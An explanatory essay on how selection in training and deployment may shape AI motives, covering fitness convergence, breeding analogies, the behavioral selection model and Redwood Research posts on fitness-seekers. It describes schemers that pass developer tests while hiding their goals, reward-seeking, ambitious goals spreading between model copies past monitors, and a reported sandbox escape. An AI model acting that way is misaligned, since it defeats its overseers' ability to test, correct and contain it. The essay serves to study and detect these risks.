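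The traits that help agents spread may also differ from those that are useful for most goals. Hendrycks contrasts instrumental convergence with "fitness convergence", the tendency of different agents to evolve traits that help them spread. The two overlap, since an AI that is hard to switch off is more likely to stay in use. But hoarding power can reduce an agent's fitness if sharing it with similar agents would help them all spread. Fitness can also favor less power, as when elephants evolve to be smaller and weaker where there are no predators. Hendrycks argues that an AI obsessed with paperclips would not be very fit among competitors without that obsession. Weighting goals by influence could therefore give less weight to the goals of the most extreme power-seekers.

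Hendrycks calls an AI "selfish" if it behaves in ways that spread its own information at others' expense, whatever it intends. An AI that automates someone's job can count as selfish even if it has no concept of a human. So the spread of AIs that are selfish in this sense would not show that AIs with power-seeking goals were spreading.

### Breeding for obedience

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that this makes selfishness likely. Dog breeding meets them too, yet breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and people often kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from breeding. Which traits evolve depends on who controls reproduction and what they want. Developers still decide which AI systems to build, copy and release, so Boudry and Friederich regard today's systems as domesticated.

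They don't equate "domesticated" with "safe". Some breeders want fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for lethality while fully controlling their reproduction. They also agree with Hendrycks that AIs would pose a grave danger if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision.

Hendrycks had anticipated the comparison with breeding and answered that competition often constrains people's choices. A company may select a ruthless agent because it would otherwise fall behind its competitors. Hendrycks added that traits that agents can hide are hard to select against. Human societies have punished aggression and deception for thousands of generations without eliminating them, because many people with these tendencies restrain themselves when they might get caught.

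Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would hide its selfishness only if it was already selfish, so hiding can't explain where the selfishness came from. They also think a gradual build-up over many generations would probably give developers a chance to respond. Their reply is a good objection to the claim that selection would create selfishness from nothing, but it is less effective against the reweighting argument, which requires only that training produce a few power-seekers by some other route.

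In *Evolvable AI*, the biologists and AI researchers Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction and decide what counts as fit, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which the environment does the selecting. They are more worried than Boudry and Friederich. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under complete, centralised human control.

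Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, supports the proposal by Müller and colleagues to ban the release of self-replicating agents, but sees no sign of selfish goals in current models. One reason is that a language model has nothing at stake once it is deployed, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. But this overlooks the decision to deploy it, since deception helps a model spread if it passes a developer's tests by hiding something. Müller and colleagues also object that people will be able to judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour. Boudry answers that dog breeders managed for millennia without understanding genetics. But dogs couldn't work out what breeders were looking for and fake it, whereas an AI system might.

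### Selection inside a single model

Motives can also compete for influence within one model. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) analyses this in terms of cognitive patterns, which are computations inside a model that affect its actions. For example, a pattern might make a cleaning robot reach for any rubbish it sees. A pattern has more influence if it changes the probabilities of the model's actions more, and in more situations. Patterns gain influence when the behaviour they cause earns a reward.

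The model predicts which patterns will have influence once the AI is deployed:

1. Work out what a pattern would make the AI do in training.
2. Draw a causal graph, a diagram of what leads to what. For a coding agent, its actions affect how many tests its code passes and how highly another AI model rates it. These two scores determine the reward, the reward determines which patterns keep their influence in deployment, and that influence affects what happens in the world later.
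3. Use the graph to judge how far the pattern's actions would cause the pattern itself to keep its influence. This is its fitness.
4. Combine the fitness with everything else that makes a pattern more or less likely, such as what the model learned before reinforcement learning. Mallen and Shlegeris call these other factors implicit priors.

Three kinds of motivation can have maximum fitness on this graph. Reward-seekers want the reward itself. Schemers want something that comes after deployment, such as long-term power. A mixture of narrower motives, such as passing tests and getting high ratings from the model that grades the code, can also earn the maximum reward if they are weighted correctly. The motives developers intended are usually less fit because rewards have flaws. For instance, if a test is wrong, an agent can score higher by writing bad code that passes it.

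All three kinds behave in the same way in training, so selection doesn't change their proportions relative to one another. In the following example, with invented figures, training favours each of them over the intended motives by a factor of ten, and developers then test the results:

| Motivation | Share before training | Relative fitness | Share after training | Pass developers' tests | Share after tests |
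| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intended motives | 60% | 1 | 13% | 100% | 25% |
| Mixture of narrow motives | 30% | 10 | 65% | 50% | 64% |
| Reward-seeking | 8% | 10 | 17% | 10% | 3% |
| Scheming | 2% | 10 | 4% | 90% | 8% |

Reward-seekers outnumber schemers four to one before and after training. The tests then almost double the share of intended motives, but they also almost double the share of schemers, because schemers try to pass.

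The implicit priors therefore matter a lot, and they don't all favour the same motivation. Simplicity may favour reward-seeking and scheming, because a single goal that applies everywhere may be easier to represent than a long list of narrow ones. Speed favours narrow habits, since a schemer has to keep working out why good performance serves its long-term goal. Training might also erode the part of a schemer that would stop pursuing reward under other circumstances, if that part is never used. Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect real models to reach maximum fitness, partly because many of the behaviours that would earn more reward never occur in training.

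The graph also separates two kinds of convergent subgoal. An agent that wants long-term power must first keep its influence, so selection strongly favours this desire. A desire to gather resources within a coding task only helps the agent earn reward, and it can't achieve maximum fitness without other motives.

### Selecting against what developers notice

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) points out that reward is only one of several things a model could want for similar reasons. A fitness-seeker wants to be selected, or wants something that leads directly to selection. It might want a high reward for the whole task or just for its current action. It might also want developers to deploy it, even if this means giving up reward.

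Developers could tell some of these apart with what the post calls an honest test. They truthfully offer the model control over its own training on an isolated computer and see what it does. A reward-seeker should set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows developers won't deploy it afterwards. A model that wants to be deployed should refuse. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and a model trained against such tests may learn not to believe it.

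If developers keep rejecting models that fail, they may end up with an aligned model, or with one that aims to be deployed and can look aligned. A developer in a race may not want to keep finding problems, because it would then have to choose between deploying a model it knows is misaligned, training against the warning signs and risking hiding them, or falling behind.

Fitness-seekers are less dangerous than schemers in some ways. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) argues that a developer could satisfy many of them with few resources, since a high reward is easy to grant. They may also be bad at cooperating. A copy that cares only about its own reward would report another copy's misbehaviour if reporting earned a reward.

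But these limited goals may not last. Suppose a model runs as 10,000 copies, and one of them adopts an ambitious long-term goal while working on a hard task. That copy has a reason to spread its goal through shared memory or messages, whereas copies whose only goal is their current reward have little reason to spread theirs. If the number of copies with the ambitious goal doubled every day, they would be a majority in less than two weeks. This rate is invented, but traits have spread between copies before. Redwood Research gives the example of a period when xAI's Grok often called itself MechaHitler on X.

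The behavioral selection model is incomplete. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that early accidents in training may determine what a model tries later, in which case a single causal graph would be of little use. For example, if developers penalise one form of cheating early on, the model may never discover a subtler form that would have been rewarded. Future AI systems may also design their successors' motives directly. Mallen has since added that the behavioral selection model leaves out reflection, in which an AI thinks about what it wants and changes its mind, and that reflection might be the main cause of AI motives.

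### Which pressure is stronger

To determine the direction of selection, researchers would have to link agents' behaviour to the influence they later gain. They could test how often released models exceed their permissions, then record how much computing power, money and access each model has a year later. The covariance in the Price equation would be positive if the models that overstep gain more influence and negative if they gain less. Researchers should compare models of similar ability, because a capable model may gain users despite its behaviour. They should also include models that developers shelved, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, since leaving them out would hide selection before release.

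That would still not distinguish restraint from concealment. To help tell them apart, developers could keep some tests out of every decision about training and release. If misbehaviour falls in the tests used for these decisions but not in the others, developers are probably selecting models that are good at passing particular tests. A fall in both is more encouraging, although a model that recognises tests in general could pass them all. Examining a model's internal computations might also help, since a model has less control over how these look than over its behaviour.

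Control over copying is another thing to watch. A reader of Boudry's essay cited an incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Evolution would also require copies that differ, persist and make further copies, so one escape doesn't amount to evolution. Unapproved copies that kept running and multiplying would be much stronger evidence that people were losing control of the selection.

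Redwood Research also proposes an experiment on how goals spread after deployment. Testers would control a small, possibly random, fraction of a model's actions and try to cause a safety failure elsewhere, for instance by passing a harmful goal to other copies. The goal will die out if each affected copy passes it to fewer than one other, on average, before monitors stop it, but if the average is above one, even a very rare goal could spread to most copies.
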